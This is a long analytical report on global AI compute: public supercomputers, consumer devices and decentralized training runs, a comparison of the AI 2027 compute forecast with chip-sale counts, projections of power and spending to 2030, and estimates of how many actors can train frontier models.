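Princeton's 300 H100s could do about 3 × 10²³ operations in a month at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. That is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens, if nobody else used the cluster.

By the same calculation, JUPITER could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, in 47 days. That training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Europe therefore has a public machine that could train a model comparable to the best open one of 2024. But the project would need data, engineers and the whole machine, and everyone else's research would have to wait. In theory, Colossus 2 could do the same work in 18 hours.

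Public supercomputers are probably too small to train a current frontier model. From 2019 to 2025, the largest industry supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If that ratio still holds, a frontier run now needs about 150,000 H100e, or more than six times JUPITER's capacity. Public machines would also have difficulty providing the compute for the experiments that precede such a run. Serving a popular chatbot to millions of people on them would be as unrealistic as training a frontier model.

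### Should governments buy more?

The argument for public compute is mainly about independence. Academics used to produce much of the field's research and could check companies' claims. According to figures cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, academics' share of large machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. If only companies can run big experiments, outsiders have to trust what the companies publish, and governments learn less about what the models can do. Companies also have little reason to pay for research that won't make money.

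Governments may also get discounts. Oak Ridge reportedly paid about half the normal price for the GPUs in Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019. It is unclear whether a laboratory could get a similar discount now, when companies are competing for chips.

Public AI supercomputers fall behind quickly. Frontier was the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2023, but it now has about 1% as much AI compute as Colossus 2. A government that wants to stay near the lead has to keep buying new chips. Matching Colossus 2 would take about $25 billion of Nvidia chips at the B300's price per H100e, while El Capitan cost about $600 million in total.

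The money could also pay for other research. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, rejected claims that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Even if he is right, a government could spend the same money on scientists' salaries or on renting chips when researchers need them. Renting avoids the risk of owning outdated machines, but it leaves academics dependent on companies they may want to investigate.

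The case for public compute looks strongest at hundreds or thousands of chips per project, enough for academics to train mid-sized models and test open ones properly at a small fraction of what companies spend. A public machine that could compete with the largest private ones is much harder to justify, unless a government wants to develop frontier models itself.

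## Gaming PCs and phones: computing power outside data centers

Gaming PCs, phones, laptops and game consoles do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and people own billions of them. Their combined peak speed is very roughly 7.5 to 75 million H100e, compared with 33 million H100e for all AI chips sold by mid-2026. Counts of AI chips therefore leave out roughly 20% to 70% of the combined total. Very little of this capacity can help train a large model, but a good gaming PC can run a capable one.

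### A rough estimate

The Steam hardware survey, from the largest online store for PC games, shows what share of gamers have each graphics card but not how many cards exist. Makers have recently shipped roughly 30–50 million desktop cards a year, and gaming laptops add more. The low case below assumes 30 million a year and a four-year life, which gives 120 million cards in use. The high case assumes 60 million a year and a five-year life, which gives 300 million.

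Most of these cards have modest computing power. The most common one on Steam in July 2026 was Nvidia's RTX 3060, with 3.71% of users, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. It can do about 100 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 0.05 H100e. The much rarer RTX 5090 can do about 840 trillion, while many older cards have no circuits for AI. The two cases are based on assumed averages of 60 and 160 trillion.

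Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* that phones sold from 2020 to 2024 have a combined speed of 9,278 exaFLOP/s. They compared this with the H100's 32-bit speed, which makes the phones equal to 156 million H100s. But an H100 is 33 times as fast at 8 bits. If the phones are no faster at 8 bits than at 32, they add up to only 4.7 million H100e. The estimate also implies that 2 billion phones were sold in 2024, but actual sales were about 1.2 billion. The low case therefore uses 6 billion phones at 1 trillion operations per second each.

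The high case uses the 6.5 billion smartphones cited in *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025). *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) gives 5–7 trillion operations per second for a phone, and the high case doubles this for 8-bit arithmetic. The resulting speed per phone is generous because many phones are cheap or old.

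The numbers for laptops and consoles are mostly guesses. As a guide to speed, a PlayStation 5 does about 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and an Xbox Series X does about 49 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

| Devices | Low case: number × operations per second | H100e | High case: number × operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 120 million × 60 trillion | 3.6 million | 300 million × 160 trillion | 24 million |
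| Phones | 6 billion × 1 trillion | 3.0 million | 6.5 billion × 12 trillion | 39 million |
| Laptops with AI processors | 100 million × 10 trillion | 0.5 million | 400 million × 40 trillion | 8 million |
| Game consoles | 80 million × 10 trillion | 0.4 million | 150 million × 50 trillion | 4 million |
| **Total** | | **7.5 million** | | **75 million** |

Phones make up half of the high total, so the answer depends heavily on how fast an ordinary phone is.

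The economist Brad DeLong made a simpler guess in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (May 2026). He put all the world's computing power at about 10²² operations per second. At 8-bit precision, that would be just 5 million H100e, which is clearly too low because AI chips alone provided four times that much at the end of 2025.

### From mostly consumer to mostly data center

In the year to January 2016, Nvidia earned about $2.8 billion from gaming and $0.3 billion from data centers. By 2026, it earned many times as much from data centers as from gaming.

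Computing power has shifted in the same direction. Shen and colleagues put the growth of consumer devices' computing power at 1.28× a year. Applying that rate backward from the mid-2026 estimate gives the consumer share at earlier dates:

| Date | AI chips sold (H100e) | Consumer devices (H100e) | Consumer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.28 million | 3–32 million | 92–99% |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | 5–52 million | 43–88% |
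| Mid-2026 | 33 million | 7.5–75 million | 19–69% |

Even if the 2022 figure for AI chips were doubled to allow for earlier sales, consumer devices would account for at least 85% of the total. Their mid-2026 share is much less certain, but the stock of AI chips has been growing so much faster that their share has clearly fallen in both cases.

### Why home computers are hard to pool

Memory is a serious limit. The usual way of training a model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs around 128 gigabytes. In July 2026, about a quarter of Steam users had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and another quarter had 8. (In November 2025, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* put the share with 16 gigabytes at only 8%. It is hard to believe that so many gamers upgraded in eight months, so the survey's sample or method may have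 changed.)

Software can get around the memory limit. *LLMQ* (2026) presents a system that can train a 7-billion-parameter model on one 16-gigabyte gaming card at about 50% utilization. But at that utilization, a card capable of 100 trillion operations per second would take almost four years to process 140 billion tokens, which is very little training text by current standards.

Training a model on many cards means connecting them over home internet, because the computers have to keep exchanging and combining what each has learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, one full exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days. The training run needed 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

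Devices are also available only when their owners aren't using them. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* puts average idle time at eight hours a day, so a phone could contribute at most a third of its capacity.

Twenty RTX 3060s have about the same rated computing power as one H100, but they draw 3,400 watts and the H100 draws 700. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the twenty cards costs about 50 cents an hour. Cloud customers pay $1.50 or more per H100e-hour, so a project could afford to compensate the cards' owners if the cards did as much useful work as an H100. They usually don't, because their connections are slow.

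Owners also have to agree to run a stranger's software, and consoles run only programs that their makers approve.

### Folding@home

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, avoided most of these problems because its work splits into independent pieces. A PC could work on one piece for hours and then send back a small result. The project peaked at 2.43 exaFLOP/s in 2020, during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Epoch AI, that was more than all the TOP500 supercomputers combined at the time.

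A hundred days at that speed would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-4. This assumes that volunteers' PCs could train a model as efficiently as they simulated proteins, but training needs far more communication between computers. About 2,500 H100s can now match the peak number of operations per second at 16 bits, though protein simulations usually need higher precision.

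### Models trained over the internet

Developers have found two main ways to cope with slow connections.

The first is to give every participant a full copy of the model and have them exchange updates less often. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run of this kind. Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. Anyone could join, so software tested whether a participant's update improved the model before accepting it.

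This method requires each participant to have hardware with a lot of memory. Everyone in the run used at least eight Nvidia B200s, and renting eight costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. The run was open to anyone in principle, but a gaming PC would not have had enough memory to take part.

The second way is to split the model, so that each computer holds only a few layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis did this with Pluralis-8B. The model had seven parts, with several copies of each on different machines. The system compressed the data passing between parts 100-fold, and copies of the same part averaged only 5% of their parameters with each other at a time.

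The table includes the largest runs by total compute and some of the more recent ones. Most FLOP figures assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Date | Participants and hardware | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B parameters) | 2024 | Approved participants, up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (40B) | 2025 | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | At least 70 participants, up to 20 at once with eight or more B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ |
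| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 330 contributed machines, about 60 at once, plus Pluralis' own | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 48 A100s in five US data centers | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | Home, cloud and marketplace GPUs | 5 × 10²¹ |

Claims about the "largest" run often refer to the number of parameters. Orion-100B, which was meant as a test of the system, has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so it used about 1/700 as much compute. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four connected nodes. This is also better evidence of feasibility than of scale.

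Covenant-72B did about as well on standard tests as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought Covenant-72B would have been a pleasure to use in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

Pluralis-8B is the best large test of consumer hardware, but much of that hardware probably wasn't in homes. The typical contributed machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC, and 22% of the machines used the L40S, a data center card. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says the company's runs combine home GPUs with rented ones. Pluralis itself ran the first and last of the model's seven parts and about a quarter of the machines for the other five parts, so contributors probably provided around half of the computing power.

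The network had a combined 16-bit speed of about 40 H100s. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak speed as an H100 cluster, which is impressive for computers connected over the internet. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could in theory do the network's 40 days of training in about a minute.

The run had more volunteers than it could accept. Of 612 would-be contributors, identified by IP address, 404 never got in, mostly because Pluralis limited the run to 60 contributed machines at a time. More copies of each part would have raised the risk of the copies drifting apart. Pluralis also required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which excludes most gamers.

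A smaller project used hardware closer to what people have at home. TAO Daily's *How IOTA is Turning People's MacBooks Into a Global AI Training Swarm* reports that 815 people trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on consumer machines in 13 days.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training had grown about 20× a year since 2020, though the largest decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading companies'. If compute had kept growing at that rate after Consilience, the largest run would have used nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by late 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, and the later runs in the table were smaller, so growth seems to have slowed sharply.

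Epoch AI thinks such networks could still grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The low figure comes from Folding@home's peak and the high one from Bitcoin, whose participants have built about $30 billion of infrastructure. But Bitcoin pays them directly, and much of its hardware is in large commercial sites, so it is weak evidence of what gamers would contribute.

### Running models at home

Running a trained model takes much less memory than training one, and a single PC can do it without exchanging data with other computers. Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

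Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1.8 terabytes per second, so it could produce at most about 100 tokens per second for one user, which is faster than most people read. The largest open models are still too big for a gaming PC, since Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes would fill 16 of these cards.

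Home computers are a poor way to serve a popular chatbot because, unlike data centers, they can't serve many users each time they read the model's weights. But their owners can run a model without a cloud company's permission and keep their data private.

Some training also consists largely of running a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on the results. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 800 nodes generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the model. Generating attempts suits scattered computers better than ordinary training does, but each computer still needs enough memory to run the model.

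### What to count

A count meant to show who can build the most advanced models can safely leave out consumer devices. Adding the 75 million H100e in phones and gaming cards would make the world's training capacity look three times as large, but the biggest training runs over the internet have used at most a few hundred H100e at a time.

For running AI models, the number of devices with enough memory is a more useful measure than their total speed. If a quarter of gaming cards have 16 gigabytes of memory, as in the Steam survey, about 30 to 75 million PCs can run a model with around 20 billion parameters. Billions of other people can use the most advanced models on their phones, which do almost none of the computing, as long as a company is willing to provide access.

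Governments can restrict access to a cloud service, but they can't easily withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Training is easier to monitor. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centers are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Training runs the size of Covenant-72B could escape rules aimed only at those data centers, but even Covenant-72B depended on servers with eight of Nvidia's best chips each, which regulators could track through sales and cloud rentals.

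## The AI 2027 forecast and other projections to 2030

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The accompanying *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chip sales are now somewhat ahead of that forecast. How much they can grow by 2030 depends mostly on money and electricity.

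### How the AI 2027 forecast works

Dean multiplied two growth rates:

**Growth in compute produced = growth in chip area produced × growth in performance per unit of area**

Measuring silicon area instead of counting chips separates real improvements from increases in chip size. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as an H100 but to use 2.4 times as much silicon, making it 2.5 times as fast per unit of area. Over three years, speed per unit of area would therefore grow about 1.35× a year.

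Dean estimated growth in chip area from the scarcest inputs. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so wafers seemed unlikely to run short before 2028. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were in much shorter supply. Dean expected capacity for both to double every year, but because newer chips would be harder to make, chip area would grow only about 1.65× a year. Multiplying 1.65 by 1.35 gives about 2.2, which Dean rounded up to 2.25× a year.

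| Year | Chip area (in H100-sized chips) | Performance per area (H100 = 1) | H100e produced | H100e at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

The scenario's more dramatic events hardly affect these totals. Dean raised the 2027 performance figure from 2.2 to 2.4 because AI might help design chips by then. Without that increase, the year's output would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

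Dean was right about the scarce inputs, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirmed for 2025.

### The forecast against the counts

The table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's counts of chips sold. The 2026 count is a projection that assumes the stock kept growing at 2.6× a year after June.

| | Dean | Count of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 5 million H100e | 5.3 million |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
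| Added in 2026 | 25 million | 32 million (projected) |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 52 million (projected) |

The forecast for 2025 was about 15% too low, which is within the uncertainty of the count. The gap for 2026 is probably real, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e this year, almost as much as Dean expected from all chip designers together.

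Dean's forecast of the stock at the end of 2025 looks more accurate than it was, because two errors partly canceled out. Dean started from a higher total than Epoch AI's and predicted slower growth in 2025 (2.1×, against 2.9×).

Some of the difference comes from definitions. Dean assumed that the world had about 2 million H100e before 2023, while Epoch AI counts only 0.28 million by the end of 2022. Dean also removes chips from the total after about four years and leaves out those with less than roughly a quarter of an H100's performance. This excludes Nvidia's H20, which Epoch AI includes. Both count chips when they are made or sold, so the smaller total of running chips isn't a fair test of the forecast.

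If the stock keeps growing at 2.6× a year, it will pass 100 million H100e in the late summer of 2027, a few months before Dean's date. If sales stay at the pace projected for late 2026, the stock will be about 90 million at the end of 2027. Dean's figure therefore looks reachable even if growth slows sharply.

Dean's power estimates were much less accurate. Dean forecast that AI data centers would need 15 gigawatts in 2025 to run 18 million H100e. Based on Epoch AI's chip power ratings, the 16 million H100e sold through September 2025 would need about 22 gigawatts, including cooling. Dean allowed 1,000 watts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, while Epoch AI's overhead figures imply about 1,700.

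Spending also ran ahead of the forecast. Dean expected spending to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but in May 2026 Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion that year.

### Who would have the compute

Dean also forecast how much compute each large company would buy in 2025. The second column below adds those purchases to the company's estimated stock at the end of 2024. (For Amazon, the 2024 stock is what remains after subtracting everyone else's share.)

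| Owner | End of 2025, Dean | End of 2025, Epoch AI | Share at end of 2025, Epoch AI | Share at end of 2027, Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million H100e | 5 million | 25% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 17% | 18% |
| Amazon | 3.6 million | 2.5 million | 13% | 18% |
| Meta | 2.6 million | 2.25 million | 11% | 9% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 1.5 million | 0.55 million | 3% | 9% |

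Dean's forecast is furthest off for xAI, whose two Memphis sites had about 1.75 million H100e in December 2026, roughly a year behind the forecast. They would have to grow fivefold in a year to reach 9% of 100 million H100e. Dean also assumed that xAI would use all its own compute, but SpaceX now rents much of it to Anthropic.

The forecast for the leading developer has held up better. Dean used OpenAI as the example and forecast that it would average 1 million H100e in 2025 and 4 million in 2026, rising to 15 million in late 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100e during 2025, averaging about 0.9 million. If it quadruples again in 2026, the year's average will be about 3.8 million. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 also fits the 10 gigawatts that Dean expected the leader to use by the end of that year.

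Dean expected the leading AI company's share of the world's compute to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. OpenAI's chips were equal to about 9% of all compute sold by the end of 2025, matching Dean's figure for the leading company around that time.

But OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than either figure Dean gives for the leader's bill that year, $30 billion and $40 billion. Anthropic isn't far behind, with spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

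Dean expected a developer to start building its own data centers in late 2026 and to own about 6% of the world's compute a year later, after spending around $90 billion. Anthropic's $125.2 billion leasing program comes close to this forecast.

Dean forecast that China's share would stay at about 12%, including compute that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. That now looks too high for 2027, because the US restricted the renting in November 2026 and Huawei is expected to produce only about 1% as much as Nvidia in 2028. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projection to 2031 and divides it among world regions, but it draws heavily on Dean's model, so its world total isn't an independent estimate.

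### Three growth rates to 2030

A simple projection starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and applies the same annual growth factor, *g*, for five years:

**Stock at the end of 2030 = 20 million × g⁵**

Turning the result into gigawatts and dollars requires assumptions about future chips:

- **Power:** Chips sold in 2026 need 1,100 watts per H100e, including cooling, which is about what a B300 needs in an efficient building. Each year's chips then do 1.26 times as much per watt, a trend that Dean took from Epoch AI, so those sold in 2030 need about 440 watts. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 need 26 gigawatts.
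- **Price:** An H100e costs $30,000 in 2026, including servers and buildings. At that price, the year's projected 32 million would cost $960 billion, in line with Epoch AI's "approach $1 trillion". Each dollar then buys 30% more compute every year, so the price falls to $10,500 in 2030.

The low end of each spending range uses that price. The high end uses an estimate from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who, according to The Information, has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Huang sells chips, but the financing of Anthropic's capacity supports his estimate. Anthropic's investors committed $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of TPU systems, and the data centers to house them have required about $11 billion in loans per gigawatt.

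| Growth per year | Stock, end of 2030 | Sold in 2030 | Total power | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 150 million H100e | 51 million | 105 GW | $0.5–1.1 trillion |
| 2× | 640 million | 320 million | 365 GW | $3.4–7 trillion |
| 2.5× | 2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1,020 GW | $12–26 trillion |

The 1.5× case is close to impossible without a crash. Even if chip designers' annual sales stayed at the 32 million H100e projected for 2026, the stock would reach 180 million.

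The 2.5× case continues the current trend in additions, but it would need power equal to about 80% of current US generating capacity (1.28 terawatts, by Dean's figure). Even the low spending estimate is around a tenth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI similarly argues that if developers try to keep quadrupling their compute, total spending would have to more than double every year once they use most of the world's chips. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

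At the lower price, the 2× case would cost around 3% of current world output. That is a lot to spend on one technology, but conceivable if AI revenue keeps growing. Meeting its power needs would be harder than funding it.

Dean's own assumptions give nearly the same result. Dean expected wafer shortages to slow the growth of chip area to 1.25× a year after 2027. If performance per area kept improving at 1.35× a year, production would grow from 60 million H100e in 2027 to about 290 million in 2030, and the stock would reach 660 million.

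### Can companies keep paying?

The five hyperscalers pay for much of the buildout. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter.

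Epoch AI's trend lines cross first for Oracle, then for Amazon in mid-2026, Alphabet and Meta in 2027, and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026), although its operating cash flow rose 30%.

All five are still profitable and can borrow. FactSet (2026) describes a shift toward debt, new shares and leasing. But a company that depends on lenders can't keep building if the lenders lose confidence.

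The table below starts from the projected 2026 figures and varies only how fast spending grows afterward, using the same price and power assumptions as before.

| Growth in spending after 2026 | Stock, end of 2030 | Total power | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 million H100e | 215 GW | $1 trillion |
| 23% a year (as fast as cash flow) | 525 million | 325 GW | $2.2 trillion |
| 70% a year (recent trend) | 1.4 billion | 750 GW | $8 trillion |

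Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of AI compute would grow sixfold in four years, because each dollar buys more compute every year. This estimate may be optimistic, since buildings and electrical transformers don't get 30% cheaper every year.

Campbell Hutcheson argues in Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's partners raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a program Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. That revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, while Dean had expected the leading developer to reach $50 billion only at the end of the year.

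The loans are less reassuring than they seem, because other companies in the AI boom guarantee most of them. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed TPU debt, but wanted 8.5% on the part Broadcom doesn't back, which would also be repaid last in a default. Google similarly backs the rent on the data centers. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic, Broadcom and Google would suffer at the same time.

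Customers currently want more than the industry can supply, and Bogaart and colleagues report that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Continued revenue growth is the best argument that companies will keep buying chips, but lenders have to judge whether that growth will last for the life of the loans.

### Memory and electricity

More spending won't add much compute if suppliers can't deliver. The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects the shortage of HBM to last through at least the end of 2027. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, names advanced packaging, gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines as other bottlenecks.

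In the IEA's central projection, the electricity use of all data centers roughly doubles from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Use by AI-focused data centers triples to 465 terawatt-hours, according to Enlit World, which is an average of 53 gigawatts over the year. If data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, as Epoch AI estimates, the AI-focused ones would need 66 to 88 gigawatts of capacity.

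That is less than even the 1.5× case needs, and not much more than the roughly 60 gigawatts that all the chips sold by the end of 2026 would need under the assumptions above. Even if all the growth that the IEA expects across all data centers went to AI, AI would have only about 90 to 120 gigawatts in 2030.

The two sets of figures already differ for 2025. The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% that year, while the stock of AI chips roughly tripled. Better chips explain only part of the gap. Some chips also had no power yet, and the IEA may be counting many AI chips as part of ordinary data centers. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, which is closer to the chip data.

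If the IEA is right about electricity, chip designers will have to sell far fewer chips than the current trend implies, or many chips will sit idle. Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, however, implies that Nvidia alone will make about 100 million H100e in 2028, which would need around 70 gigawatts of new capacity in one year.

McKinsey's projection is in between. McKinsey estimates that demand for data centers could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of close to $7 trillion, according to The Information. That much power would support about 240 million H100e if AI chips used all of it.

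Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants on site, as xAI did in Memphis. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centers by 2030. But a site without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, and turbines are scarce after orders jumped 70% in 2025.

A few hundred million H100e at the end of 2030 seems the most reasonable expectation. Companies could afford that without spending much more each year than they do now, but it would require more electricity than the IEA expects AI to get.

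### Targets and signed deals

Announcements of future capacity mix forecasts with targets and firm deals, which deserve very different weights:

| Plan or projection | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TPU systems for Anthropic | Over 1 GW | Lenders have committed $34.5 billion |
| Five data centers for Anthropic | 1.43 GW | Developers have borrowed $15.2 billion |
| Platform of Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone | Over 20 GW through 2028 | Target |
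| OpenAI's capacity in 2027 | "Low double-digit" GW | Internal forecast |
| On-site gas plants for US data centers | 47 GW | Pipeline, partly only proposed |

The first two rows overlap because the data centers will house the TPU systems. The deal for the gigawatt of TPUs is the first on the 20-gigawatt platform, so investors have financed only about 5% of that target. Lenders release the committed money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and they expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

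At the TPU v7's efficiency, the platform's 20 gigawatts would power almost 28 million H100e. Adding this to OpenAI's forecast would count some compute twice, because the platform is meant to serve both Anthropic and OpenAI. Builders have cleared land or started construction for only about a fifth of the planned gas projects.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Financial analysts' forecasts of capital spending have been consistently too low. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, December 2025) reported that the five big companies were widely expected to spend over $600 billion in 2026, 36% more than in 2025. The IEA now expects growth of 75%, about twice that rate. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

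The IEA has forecast data centers' electricity use well so far. In April 2025, its *Energy demand from AI* projected that all data centers would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, almost the same as the current projection. Their use grew 17% in 2025, as the IEA expected. But AI-focused data centers used only about a third of the total that year, so this is weak evidence that the IEA has judged AI's growth correctly.

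Extrapolating a trend can also give too high a number. In January 2026, Epoch AI put growth at 3.3× a year. At that rate, sales would have risen from 13 million H100e in 2025 to 43 million in 2026, about a third more than now seems likely. Dean's 25 million was about a fifth too low. An error of that size in the annual growth rate matters little over one year, but over five years it is the difference between 640 million H100e and 2 billion.

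## How many actors can train and deploy frontier models

In late 2026, at least nine companies have enough AI chips, owned or rented, to repeat the largest training run whose size is publicly known. Only four clearly have enough to compete at the frontier, and three others might. Competing takes more chips because a single training run uses only a small part of a leading developer's compute.

### One training run

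The compute that goes into a training run depends on the number of chips, how fast they work and how long they run:

**Training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds**

The largest known training run is still Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 and Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some newer models have probably used more, but their developers publish too little to tell. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters have been training at Colossus 2. Estimating their training compute would also require knowing the amount of training text and the share of parameters used for each token.

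An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, 145,000 H100e would finish Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

| Site | H100e | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,500 | 620 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 180 |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 52 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,100,000 | 13 |
| Colossus 2, December 2026 | 1,475,000 | 10 |

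Older models are even easier to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Colossus 2 now has four times as much compute as that site had then, so it could do this about 90 times a month.

The estimate of 145,000 H100e could easily be off by a factor of two. Training at 8 bits could nearly halve it, but 40% utilization is optimistic for some runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for ordinary training on H800s, and much less for reinforcement learning. If half of the operations ran at 10% utilization and the rest at 40%, the run would need about 360,000 H100e.

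Horinger's estimate of 180 days is also optimistic. If DeepSeek's researchers are right that Huawei's 910C has only 60% of an H100's performance, the run would take about 230 days, not counting any delays from software failures.

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Over nine months, the Grok 4 run would need 53,000 H100e.

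Renting the chips for the 100-day version would cost about $0.5 billion at $1.50 per H100e-hour, or $1.6 billion at $4.50, the rate Google appears to be paying SpaceX. Many large companies and governments could afford that if they could find a supplier with enough free capacity.

### Why one run is too low a bar

The final run comes at the end of a long series of experiments. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. According to Denain and Wu, the final runs of released models took only a minority of research and development (R&D) compute spending at all three companies they could check:

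| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

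Money is the more useful measure for counting chips because it roughly tracks how long a developer occupies them. The Grok 4 run takes 14.5 million chip-days. If that is 9.6% of a year's R&D, as at OpenAI, the developer needs about 410,000 H100e all year. At MiniMax's higher share, it needs 175,000.

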